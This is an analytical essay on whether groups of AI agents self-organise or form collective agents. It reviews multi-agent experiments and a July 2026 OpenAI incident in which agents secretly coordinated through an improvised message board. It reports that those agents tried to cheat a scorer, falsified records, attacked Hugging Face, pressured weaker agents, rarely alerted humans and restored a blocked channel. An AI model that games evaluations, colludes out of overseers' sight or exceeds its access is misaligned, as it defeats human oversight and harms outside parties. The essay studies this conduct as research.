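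For AI, this means that the same software could be part of an agent on one kind of chip and not on another. Those who care about whether a system has a point of view may accept that. But this dependence on hardware makes Φ a poor guide to whether a network of AI agents is dangerous. Calculating Φ for such a network would also be infeasible, because it requires considering every possible state of the system and a huge number of ways to divide it into parts.

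### Synergy without goals, and goals without synergy

An exclusive-or gate has as much synergy as two bits can have about a third, but it has no goals, because what happens after it gives its output doesn't affect its behaviour. The ten flickering lights come closer to having a goal, since they preserve a feature of the whole over time. But if someone switched one light on by hand and made the total odd instead of even, the lights would keep it odd. They wouldn't restore the even total, so they are not goal-directed. Riedl likewise warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy, which also arises in very simple systems.

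A group that has a goal won't necessarily score high either. A group that held some outcome perfectly steady would be very good at pursuing a goal, but because the outcome never varied, there would be no uncertainty about it to reduce. All the mutual information would be zero, and so would the practical score, so an observer would have to disturb the outcome to detect the goal.

Large groups of AI agents are likely to be copies of one model, which will affect their scores on these measures. Riedl and Rosas argue that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can't produce synergy, because each provides the same information as the rest. The units that synchronise in Tissot and colleagues' model would score poorly for this reason, even though synchronising helps them.

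But copies of a model can behave differently. In Riedl's first condition, ten copies of GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and still showed some synergy, because each copy's output was partly random. And if one copy is given the general's coin toss and another the disguised order, they have as much synergy as two couriers could, even though their weights are identical.

Copies that do behave alike could still be dangerous. With synergy, an order can be read only by combining two couriers' notes, so losing either note makes it unreadable. With redundancy, each courier carries the plain order, and any surviving copy is enough. A thousand copies that all pursued the same harmful goal would likewise be hard to stop one at a time, yet they could score zero on a measure of synergy.

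## Whether groups of AI agents organise themselves in experiments

Slight synergy, like that in Riedl's number-guessing groups, does not show what the agents have organised themselves to do, if anything. Researchers have to watch what groups do to find out.

Researchers who observe a group of AI agents may see coordination, a shared norm or the pursuit of an outcome as a group. Agents coordinate when their actions fit together, like those of two people carrying a table. They share a norm when they all keep to one option because the others do, although another would have worked as well, as with driving on the right. They pursue an outcome as a group only if they restore it after something disturbs it. A norm can look like a goal until it is disturbed. If a country switched sides of the road overnight, drivers would keep to the new side and wouldn't try to restore the old one.

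*From Text to Life* (2024) defines self-organisation as order across a whole system that arises spontaneously from local interactions among its parts. It concluded that agents built on language models did not seem to show this. Groups of these agents have since been found to form norms in this way, but there is still very little evidence that they form goals.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the clearest experiment on norms. They put 24 copies of one language model in a group and repeatedly paired two at random. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. An agent could see only its own last five rounds, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

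One letter became dominant in the groups of all four models tested, which were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. This took no more than about 15 rounds for all but the oldest model. Groups of 200 also reached agreement, at a similar speed. The agents had a reason to match their partners, but nobody had asked them to agree as a group, so the norm organised itself.

The groups also favoured some letters over others. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose Q 49.2% of the time, which shows no detectable preference. Yet groups of these agents tended to settle on M, because of how agents responded to past mismatches. An agent that had chosen M when its partner chose Q, and then Q when its partner chose M, went back to M 85% of the time. When those two rounds happened in the opposite order, it went back to Q only 45% of the time.

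Ashery and colleagues conclude that studying agents in isolation won't easily reveal a bias like this. An agent's first choice doesn't reveal it, but they traced the bias by giving a single agent different histories. With a memory of five rounds, there are only 4⁵ = 1,024 complete histories to try when agents choose between two letters, but 100⁵, or ten billion, when they choose among ten. Running the group then becomes the only practical way to detect the bias, which is close to what Bedau meant by weak emergence.

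Once a group had agreed, the researchers added agents that always used the other letter. Earlier experiments with people had suggested that about 25% of a group must do this to overturn a convention. Among the AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had first agreed on.

Llama 3.1 groups that began in complete agreement on Q drifted to M without any holdouts. This is as close as any of the experiments comes to showing a group that pursues an outcome against disturbance. Nobody gave the groups the goal of using M, and they reached it from different starting points. But a marble in a bowl also settles at the bottom from different starting points, and nothing suggests that the agents would have gone round an obstacle to get back to M. It is probably best to call M a norm that the groups strongly tend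 towards.

### Following the majority

Groups can also agree when nothing rewards them for it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, studied agents that each hold one of two opinions and can change it in light of what the others think. If m is the lead of one opinion over the other, from −1 to 1, an agent's chance of choosing that opinion is roughly

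P = ½(1 + tanh βm)

where β is the strength of the majority's pull. Suppose the group is split 52 to 48, so m is 0.04. If β is 2 and everyone chooses again, the expected split is about 54 to 46, and the lead keeps growing. If β is ½, the split shrinks to about 51 to 49. Small leads therefore grow into consensus only when β is greater than 1.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), reports a curve of this shape for the opinions "k" and "z". When the opinions were "yes" and "no", the model preferred one word so strongly that an agent might not join even a unanimous group. Ashery and colleagues also note that group size limits this kind of unrewarded agreement, as one would expect if the pull weakens as groups grow.

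Following the majority is useful when any shared choice will do, but it can be harmful when one answer is right. Dolan (2026), in *artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes two later studies suggesting the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, groups deliberated over several rounds, and the majority's view tended to win even though the moderator began by opposing it. When the researchers presented one agent as an authority, others dropped plans that met the required standards and adopted that agent's plan.

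In the same researchers' simulated markets, sellers with no way to make agreements sometimes came to keep prices high. Agents competing for cheap computing time could pay for priority, and pairs of them sometimes moved each other up the queue while the rest waited. Warnings against such behaviour often failed as long as it was profitable and nothing enforced the rule.

The experiment is better evidence of coordination than of a group goal. Prices that stay high after a warning look a little like an outcome the group is defending, but each seller earns more when prices are high, so each has its own reason to ignore the warning. A more telling test would be to add a seller that undercuts the rest and see whether the others act together to bring the price back up, even when this costs them money.

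Agreement can also make a group worse at achieving a goal it already has. Zomer and De Domenico (2026), in *Unraveling the emergence of collective behavior in networks of cognitive agents*, had language-model agents search together for the best value of a mathematical function. They compared the agents with a standard method in which particles move towards good points that they or their neighbours have found. Individual agents made better decisions than the particles, but the group tended to settle too early on a point that was good but not the best. Changing which agents could communicate reduced this problem, but usually made the search slower than the particles'.

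These agents coordinated on a goal that the experimenters had set. They were weak at delayed gratification, which Watson requires of a goal-directed system. In a second task, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's account of segregation, the agents interacted locally and tended to favour others like themselves. The patterns they formed differed from those of simple particles, so an agent's intelligence can change the kind of order that emerges even when it doesn't improve the result.

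### Twenty-five agents and one canvas

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks*, Auber (2026) gave agents no task except to look at a shared canvas and do something together. Each agent controlled a 20-by-20-pixel square and could see the whole canvas. When people use the same program, they often imitate one another. In one kindergarten class, a child drew a small house, and within minutes near-identical houses covered the canvas.

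When twenty-five AI agents shared a canvas, each drew an elaborate pattern in its own square and justified it at length, but the canvas as a whole remained disorganised. Auber's explanation is that people simplify and copy when a scene becomes too complicated to take in, while a language model can always produce a longer description.

Auber then limited the number of words an agent could use to describe the canvas. Agents that could stay within the limit were free to act on their descriptions, while the others had to copy a neighbour. Simple shapes soon spread across the squares. This is weak evidence for self-organisation, because the agents were following instructions to copy. The session that Auber illustrates also had only nine drawing agents instead of 25, which may have made agreement easier.

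In the next version, Auber dropped the word limit and added an observer, another copy of the model, which scored the whole canvas for "unexpectedness":

U = C_w − C_d

Here C_w measures how complicated the picture was to produce, and C_d measures how complicated it is to describe. A recognisable animal scores well because it takes many well-chosen pixels to draw but only one word to name. The agents began to complete one another's shapes. An eye drawn by one agent grew into a face, and an oval next to something like a cat became "a cat drinking milk".

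This is much better evidence of coordination, since nobody had asked for a cat. But the agents were all trying to raise the same score, so the cat was a means to a goal Auber had given them.

The last version also ranked the agents by how well they predicted the effect of their actions on the canvas, and showed everyone the ranking. Some agents became leaders whom others copied, until a new pattern appeared elsewhere and different agents took over. Auber is mainly interested in this inequality, and reports that some agents were copied more than others even before the ranking existed. The old patterns matter more to the question of group goals, because a group that had adopted a pattern as its goal would have repaired it, whereas these agents moved on to the next one.

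Auber calls the experiments preliminary. The sessions lasted about an hour, every agent ran on the same model, and the experiments did not control for an agent's position on the canvas or the wording of its prompt.

### Teams that do worse than a single agent

Even a team that starts with a goal may pursue it less well than one of its members would. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked nine Claude agents, a manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 patients. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the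 others, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

The agents had to choose between lives and money, and teams tended to give less weight to lives than a single copy of the same model did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the software was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single copy. The difference was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at three points, so a model's capability did not reliably predict the size of its gap.

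Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap on the sepsis task to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who each leave an emergency for someone else to handle. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice missed cases, or to fix them. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours.

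This evidence is fairly good but has some weaknesses. Another Claude model identified the behaviours by reading transcripts, and it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced its judgment. On the news task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Letting the agents chat as a group or review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for everyone and make one programmer responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change anyone's code. The researchers had told the manager to do this, so the structure that made the team more unified came from outside it.

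Agents that work for different people have even less to unite them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents whose users shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order. They compared teams, with one agent for each user, to a single coordinating agent that served everyone. The scores for the budget and the queue are percentages of the best possible result, and those for the clinic are percentages of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking whoever lost a slot:

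| Setting and model | One coordinator | Team that can communicate |
|---|---|---|
| Budget, Opus 5 | 64 | 30 |
| Budget, Sonnet 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Software queue, Opus 5 | 92 | 81 |
| Software queue, Sonnet 5 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, Opus 5 | 84 | 71 |
| Clinic, Sonnet 5 | 74 | 65 |

Communication helped greatly with the budget, where silent teams managed only 7% and 2%. In the clinic, where agents could also read shared notes on each patient, communication often did not help or made results worse. Opus 5 teams succeeded with 81% of patients when they could not send messages and 69.5% when they could.

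In some scenarios, the facts about a patient's urgency arrived over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. A group can therefore have the information it needs and still not act on it, which is another reason not to treat measures of information as measures of agency.

### Whether larger groups are more united

In the budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16, so the number of active agents per team fell from two or three to one or two. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so the number stayed at three or four. Most of the additional agents did nothing. The tasks may explain some of the drop, because Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes.

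A similar decline appears among much simpler agents. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes simulated agents that learned through rewards to harvest apples from a shared orchard. Groups of two to four managed the orchard well, but groups of five to seven overharvested and all did worse. An agent that picks an apple gets the whole benefit, while the loss from slower regrowth falls on the whole group. If that loss is shared equally, an agent bears half of the loss it causes in a group of two but only a seventh in a group of seven.

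*OpenSocialJax* (2026) tested current, more capable language models on an orchard like this one and on a river that stays productive only if somebody cleans it. None fully solved either task. One agent reasoned, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

In the letter game, by contrast, groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as groups of 24. Incentives probably explain the difference. An agent that uses an unpopular letter loses points almost every time it plays, however large the group, while an agent that takes too many apples can leave more of the resulting shortage to others as the group grows. So adding members does not necessarily make a group more united, and can easily make it less united.

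Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, is the largest case so far. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied it in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, when it had about 2.6 million agents, which could post, comment and vote. The average content of a day's posts soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained as different from one another as before, so the agents did not seem to be converging. Agents mostly ignored feedback and did not become more like those they interacted with. No lasting leaders emerged, and the agents did not agree on who was influential.

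Li and colleagues conclude that large numbers and frequent contact are not enough to make agents adapt to a society, and they attribute this to the lack of a shared memory. If they are right, we should expect more unity from agents that keep common records, such as the OpenAI agents that used a message board in July 2026. But Moltbook's agents also had much less to gain from agreeing than the agents in the letter game.

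It is also unclear how independent the agents were. Li and colleagues say that no human users took part, but *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the platform, cites a security report that calls Moltbook a social network "any human can control". If people were directing many of the accounts, the lack of unity would be weaker evidence about AI agents.

### Whether prompts, training or interaction explain the patterns

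Prompts clearly explain a good deal of how the agents organise. Auber's agents copied one another when their instructions required it. In the clinic, adding three instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. One of these instructions was not to pass urgent patients on to any alternative to a same-day visit. *Multi-agent systems powered by large language models* reports that simulated ants run by a language model gathered food about as well as ants that follow fixed rules, but only with very carefully designed instructions.

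Training also affects the results, sometimes in trivial ways. When Ashery and colleagues offered agents the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because nearly every agent chose it from the start. In *Emergence of Scale-Free Networks in Social Interactions among Large Language Models* (2023), agents chose whom to connect with, and some networks became extremely centralised because the model favoured certain names. The effect went away when the researchers renamed the agents. Models also differ in how they treat one another. In the budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

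*Same Method, Different Task* (2026) describes a simulation in which each Claude agent took so little from what it believed was a common resource that it risked its own survival. Nothing one agent took affected any other, so there was no common resource to protect, even though the group looked as if it had learned to cooperate. The agents were apparently acting out a familiar story about shared resources, which they could have learned from human writing or picked up from the way the experiment described the situation.

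Still, interaction can add something, since the preference for M appeared only after agents had met others, although it depended on how training had taught them to react. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied agents that choose their own collaborators. In such networks, agents with many connections attract still more, and inequalities build up. These agents can change their relations, as the units in Watson's models do, but an unequal network structure does not amount to a goal.

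*Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should stop treating these explanations as rivals. Psychologists had a similar debate about whether character or situation explains what people do. Interactionists hold that both do, because different people respond differently to the same situation. An AI agent's "character" is what training has built into it, and its situation includes its prompt and the messages it receives.

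Ferrarotti and colleagues write this as a loop:

hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

Here hᵢ is the state of agent i, eᵢ is what it observes of its surroundings, and dᵢ is what it learns from the other agents, which depends on all their states a moment earlier. The function fᵢ is how the agent responds, and comes largely from training. Testing agents one at a time can mislead because an agent tested alone may never receive the messages that a group would send it.

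Interaction changes only the text the model works with, not its weights, so a habit that an agent has picked up from a group may disappear when the agent starts a new conversation. The norm of using M therefore exists in the agents' memories of recent rounds and in their trained tendency to copy what worked.

Ferrarotti and colleagues want more experiments that identify causes. These are much easier to run with AI agents than with people, because researchers can return a group to an earlier moment, change one message, and run it again. They have to compare whole groups, though, because changing one agent's prompt also changes what its neighbours receive. Researchers could usefully compare agents that talk to one another with agents that receive recorded messages from a different group. If both behave alike, live interaction isn't needed to explain the behaviour. The interactionist approach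 gives researchers a way to find out why a group organised itself, but it doesn't predict which groups will.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows a group finding a new way to restore an outcome that nobody had given it. Few could have shown this, because the researchers usually stopped once a pattern had formed. One obstacle to testing for it is the amount of computation needed. Running an Opus 5 team once through each of 74 scenarios from *Worse Together* takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. But a first attempt could use something that needs as little computation as the letter game.

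The experimenters would let a group run until the outcome settled, and record what they took that outcome to be before intervening. They would then disturb it, for example by rewriting half the agents' memories so that Q appeared to have been the popular letter. They would also replace all the members, one at a time, with copies that had no memories.

The norm in Ashery and colleagues' experiment might well survive even if all 24 original agents were replaced one by one. When there were two letters to choose from, an agent switched after about 97% of failed rounds, so a newcomer that started with Q would soon be using M like everybody else. Surviving a change of members is therefore not enough to show that a group has a goal.

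Experimenters could learn more by removing M from the list. Agents with only a norm would settle on another letter, but a group that was pursuing M might try to refer to it some other way, such as "the letter after L". The agents would need more freedom to do this than the original game gives them.

The experimenters would also have to find out whether the goal belonged to the group or to its individual members. If a fresh copy working alone also tried to bring back M, the goal would have come from its training or instructions, and a group of such copies would only be pursuing a goal its members already had. Using a different model for the newcomers would help show whether the outcome depended on the tendencies of one model. The best evidence for an emergent goal would be newcomers that ignore an outcome when alone but restore it when together, by a route the original members never used.

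## Whether 1,200 OpenAI agents formed a collective agent in July 2026

Few laboratory experiments give agents enough time and freedom to show whether a group will pursue goals of its own. OpenAI accidentally created these conditions in July 2026 while testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 computer-security tasks. It launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another in an internal software store. In less than a week they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, mostly while looking for ways to cheat the test and falsify the records of what they had done. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly in the hope of learning how the test was scored.

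*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

### From a request for help to a division of labour

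The main message board began on the evening of 8 July. An agent had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same software store, and posted a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One newcomer wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

Agents soon gave themselves names, marked messages as questions or answers, and addressed them to particular agents. They also developed rules for managing what they shared. An agent could be the "owner" of a job, call a HOLD to pause work, or VETO a plan. In one case, two agents were using a computer that the group had broken into. One considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to some data, and asked the others to consent or veto. The second agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security), and the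 first dropped the idea.

Mailboxes show how a convention could catch on. On 9 July, an agent created a directory where others could leave it replies, because the main list had grown too long, but nobody posted there. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first attempt, created its own mailbox and told others how to use it. A third mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes another agent had looked at it and copied the pattern. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes. Unlike the letters in Ashery and colleagues' game, any of which would have worked if everyone chose it, a mailbox was better than the existing alternative, which helps to explain why two agents invented it separately.

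Delegation developed just as quickly. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent decided to build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. When the investigators sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

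Some projects needed volunteers to risk their own chance of passing. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so anything its submission revealed about the scoring could help only the remaining agents. Other experiments could permanently ruin the volunteer's task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent agreed to an experiment, reasoning "We should obey collective", and then asked for two more hours to work on its own task. Another agent urged it to "please honor commit", and it decided to go ahead, but the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment. The investigators think such experiments helped the group reach results that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone.

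### Where coordination broke down

The rules did not always work. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. Only that agent was allowed to write the file, so a teammate hesitated to replace it. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in an earlier emergency, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The file's owner later came back and thanked the teammate. But another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, and went ahead when none replied. Elsewhere, agents ignored HOLDs, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its team's work.

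The agents also lost days because of a shared false belief. They had found a way to cheat within hours, but they had read that the scorer would check how they got their answers. Much of their later work was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

The agents were sometimes better at correcting mistakes. When their computers began to reset without warning, some agents blamed a lack of memory, but dropped the theory after others reported counterexamples. Several agents later hurried an experiment because they believed a forecast of more resets, which did not come when predicted. By 13 July the group still had no general method it trusted to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to judge how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

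### How far the investigators could check the story

Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, often running to many millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, search and summarise them. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that the analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated those agents were. This is a serious problem for judging whether the agents formed a larger agent, because the bias probably favours the conclusion that they did.

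GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra said that the investigators would have found it very hard to notice if GPT-5.6 Sol had held back the most worrying material, though they did not think it had.

The investigators gathered better evidence over three visits to OpenAI, which totaled six days. On the second visit, they had transcripts for only about 30% of the relevant activity. Cotra recalled that they still didn't know whether the talk of holds and vetoes had any function or was "some sort of weird play-acting". On the third visit, they had nearly all the transcripts and could follow a project from one agent to the next. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced each one, and each of six more to an agent that had probably written it or set it up.

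It is therefore fairly certain that agents divided up work and acted on one another's messages. Figures that depend on interpreting messages, such as the 10% of assignments, are less certain. About 7% of the transcripts contain entries that agents falsified, but the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI also withheld some details as trade secrets and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote.

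### Grinbaum's case that something larger formed

Programmers often build swarms of agents on purpose. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes the usual kind as a way of managing prompts, in which one program breaks a job into steps and sends each step to another. OpenAI launched these agents separately, without any such arrangement, and they created their roles through the messages they sent.

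In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) argues that this produced a new social entity. He distinguishes the message board, which stored text, from "the Board", the social order that the agents created by using it. He calls this order self-transcendent, meaning that the agents produced it together and it then constrained them as if from outside. The first agent to write HOLD was making a request, but an agent that arrived two days later found an established rule and had to decide whether to follow it.

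Grinbaum emphasises that the Board outlasted its members. The founder handed on its notes, other agents took over existing projects, and later agents followed the conventions of earlier ones. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages with a code that proved who had sent them. Wijk and colleagues found that 19 agents sent 429 signed messages that day, and that a later wave of agents rediscovered the Board and adopted the practice. OpenAI reports that on 19 July, agents running on a different model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain control of the software store. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, judging by OpenAI's account, these later agents seemed to have finished a project the first group had not completed.

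Agents also cited the group as a reason for their actions. They deferred to vetoes, honoured commitments, and sometimes brought concerns about misconduct to the board instead of to people. In all the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did.

Grinbaum places the Board somewhere between a mere collection and a corporation, because it had no unified way of making decisions and nobody could hold it responsible. He does not conclude that it was an agent in the full sense. He compares it with queues and markets, which people create and which then constrain them. The comparison is apt, but it shows that self-transcendence proves little about agency, since a queue can make people wait without having any goal.

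Grinbaum also warns that people tend to attribute a founder and a single will to such groups. He uses "Hermon moment" for any retelling that turns a gradual process into a founding act, after the ancient *Book of the Watchers*, in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* comes close to this when it describes an organisation in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. That boss sent about a tenth of the assignments and did not lead the attack.

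OpenAI also describes the agents as a collective, calling the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". But it explains the incident in terms of the individual agents: they had impossible tasks, they were very persistent, and messages from other agents drew them away from what they were supposed to do.

### What copying and training explain

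About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that so many copies with similar prompts are "like one guy, really". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that copies may misbehave in correlated ways. Such similarity would help explain why agents understood one another's cryptic messages at once and why so few objected. Of 533 agents active on the board when the attack took off, over 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused because it considered the activity malicious.

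The agents were copies with identical dispositions, but they took on different roles because they had different tasks and budgets and had read different messages. These differences are enough to produce a division of labour, but not a further agent made up of all of them, since two colleagues can also divide a job without forming a further agent.

Training probably explains much of their willingness to cooperate. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an approved tool. When OpenAI later reviewed the training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised their own channels and that training had reinforced this. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. Cotra thinks training cannot explain everything,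 because agents never had the chance to practise the whole plan. They had to combine familiar habits with general planning ability.

The history of the boards is the best evidence that agents brought these habits with them. Agents in training had been leaving one another notes since May. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the software store, erasing the old messages, and restricted what agents could do there. Two days later, new agents were communicating again by a different method.

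The new agents' tendency to build a board was apparently in the model's weights, so each copy had it before meeting any others. The agents had no old messages to learn from, but OpenAI says that they ran on a model trained while the earlier board was in use. They started two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart, and the founder of the second did not know about the first. One would also expect a collective agent to bring back an outcome by a new route after people block it, so the board's return alone does not show whether the agents formed one.

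The events of 12 July are harder to interpret. At about 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. They included all 11 agents that the analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. We would expect this if a few leaders had been directing everybody else, but activity would have fallen anyway because many ordinary members stopped too, and the attack had produced little that helped with the scorer. By 13 July the remaining agents had another important coordinator, which posted the first signed message, so the group could still organise itself without its old leaders, at least on a smaller scale.

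### Whether the group had a goal that its members lacked

OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. A task from this set was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating, so it would benefit from a cheat that worked for everybody.

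Each agent had its own reason to adopt the goal of fooling the scorer, and OpenAI's training records show that agents had also cheated while working alone. The goal looks emergent because nobody had given it to the agents and their instructions ruled out the shortcuts they were looking for. But forming a group changed how they pursued the goal much more than it changed the goal itself.

The reasons that agents gave for attacking Hugging Face point the same way. The investigators' AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found these among their reasons:

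| Reason | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain tools or access that the group could share | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Because another agent assigned it, or to divide the labour | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications closely. If they are roughly right, nearly every agent had a reason related to its own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping the others. By the same count, 66 wanted shared tools or access. Cotra finds the agents' motives much more worrying than those behind the cheating six months earlier, partly because these agents spent days trying to expand their general capabilities without a clear idea of how that would help them cheat.

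The best candidate for an emergent goal is helping the collective. OpenAI didn't intend it, and some agents pursued it to their own detriment. In the river-cleaning simulation, one agent planned to leave the work to others, but Wijk and colleagues noticed no such free-riding on the board. Agents freely shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. According to Cotra, one agent whose task was possible solved it honestly, then used the result to confirm that a cheat it didn't need would work for the others.

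In an online discussion, *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us*, one participant saw altruistic cooperation emerging in the swarm. Another replied that the swarm consisted entirely of individuals that already cared more about reaching the goal than about obeying the law or avoiding damage.

Volunteers often gave up less than it might seem, because many believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they had not properly earned. One still had a very large budget, but reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". To take invented numbers, suppose an agent like this thought it had a 1% chance of passing, and that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by a tenth of a percentage point each. On average, the others would gain 0.3 passes between them, while the volunteer would lose 0.01. Volunteering would be worthwhile even if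 the agent cared only slightly more than a thirtieth as much about another's success as about its own.

Agents did weigh such losses. The agent that first proposed using final submissions to learn about the scorer later planned a riskier version for its own submission. It dropped the plan when it decided the extra information was not worth endangering its result. Cotra concludes that the agents' altruism was "not absolute", and that they would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others but not for a small one.

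A mild concern for other agents, already present in every copy, could therefore explain most of what happened. The agents would then share the goal of helping the collective in the way that football supporters all want their team to win, which does not require the crowd itself to want it too.

Grinbaum has a point, however, that interaction can shift what agents aim at. The agent that asked for two more hours seems to have gone ahead partly because it had made a promise and others were counting on it. It could not have had this reason before it found the board. Interaction gave agents new obligations, even if these mostly served aims they already had. This resembles Watson's models, in which a group becomes better at getting its members what they want.

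### Testing the group against three standards of agency

On the view that only self-maintaining systems have goals of their own, the group is far from qualifying. Its members did renew parts of their organisation by saving notes on the board, where a reset would not erase them, briefing several successors and replacing lost coordinators. But OpenAI supplied the computers, the electricity and every new member. The board grew on 10 and 11 July because OpenAI launched more agents, and the investigators report no attempt by the agents that survived 12 July to start replacements.

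The evidence is more mixed on List and Pettit's requirement that a group have its own way of forming judgments. The agents settled some questions together, such as whether to send the email, and acted on the answers. But they had no procedure for deciding what the whole group should believe or do. A veto might bind everybody, last 40 seconds, or have no effect. The published findings also don't include a case in which the group held to a judgment that most of its members rejected, which would be the clearest sign that the group's views were more than those of its members.

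Some of the smaller teams came closer to being a collective agent. The team with the missing file had an owner, a rule about who could write, a precedent for emergencies and a way to object. It also had a common plan and acted on it. It may have been a group agent for a few hours, in the modest sense that a committee is one. The investigators searched all the transcripts for team structures but did not have time to read many of the results, so there may have been many more teams like this.

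If a group is an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behaviour, the case that the whole group was an agent is stronger. We would expect a single agent that wanted to fool the scorer to move its effort to whichever approach looked most promising, and to use its least valuable members for dangerous experiments. On 11 July, the share of agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% once one of them had found a way in. Recruiters also looked for agents that had little budget left or thought they had already failed.

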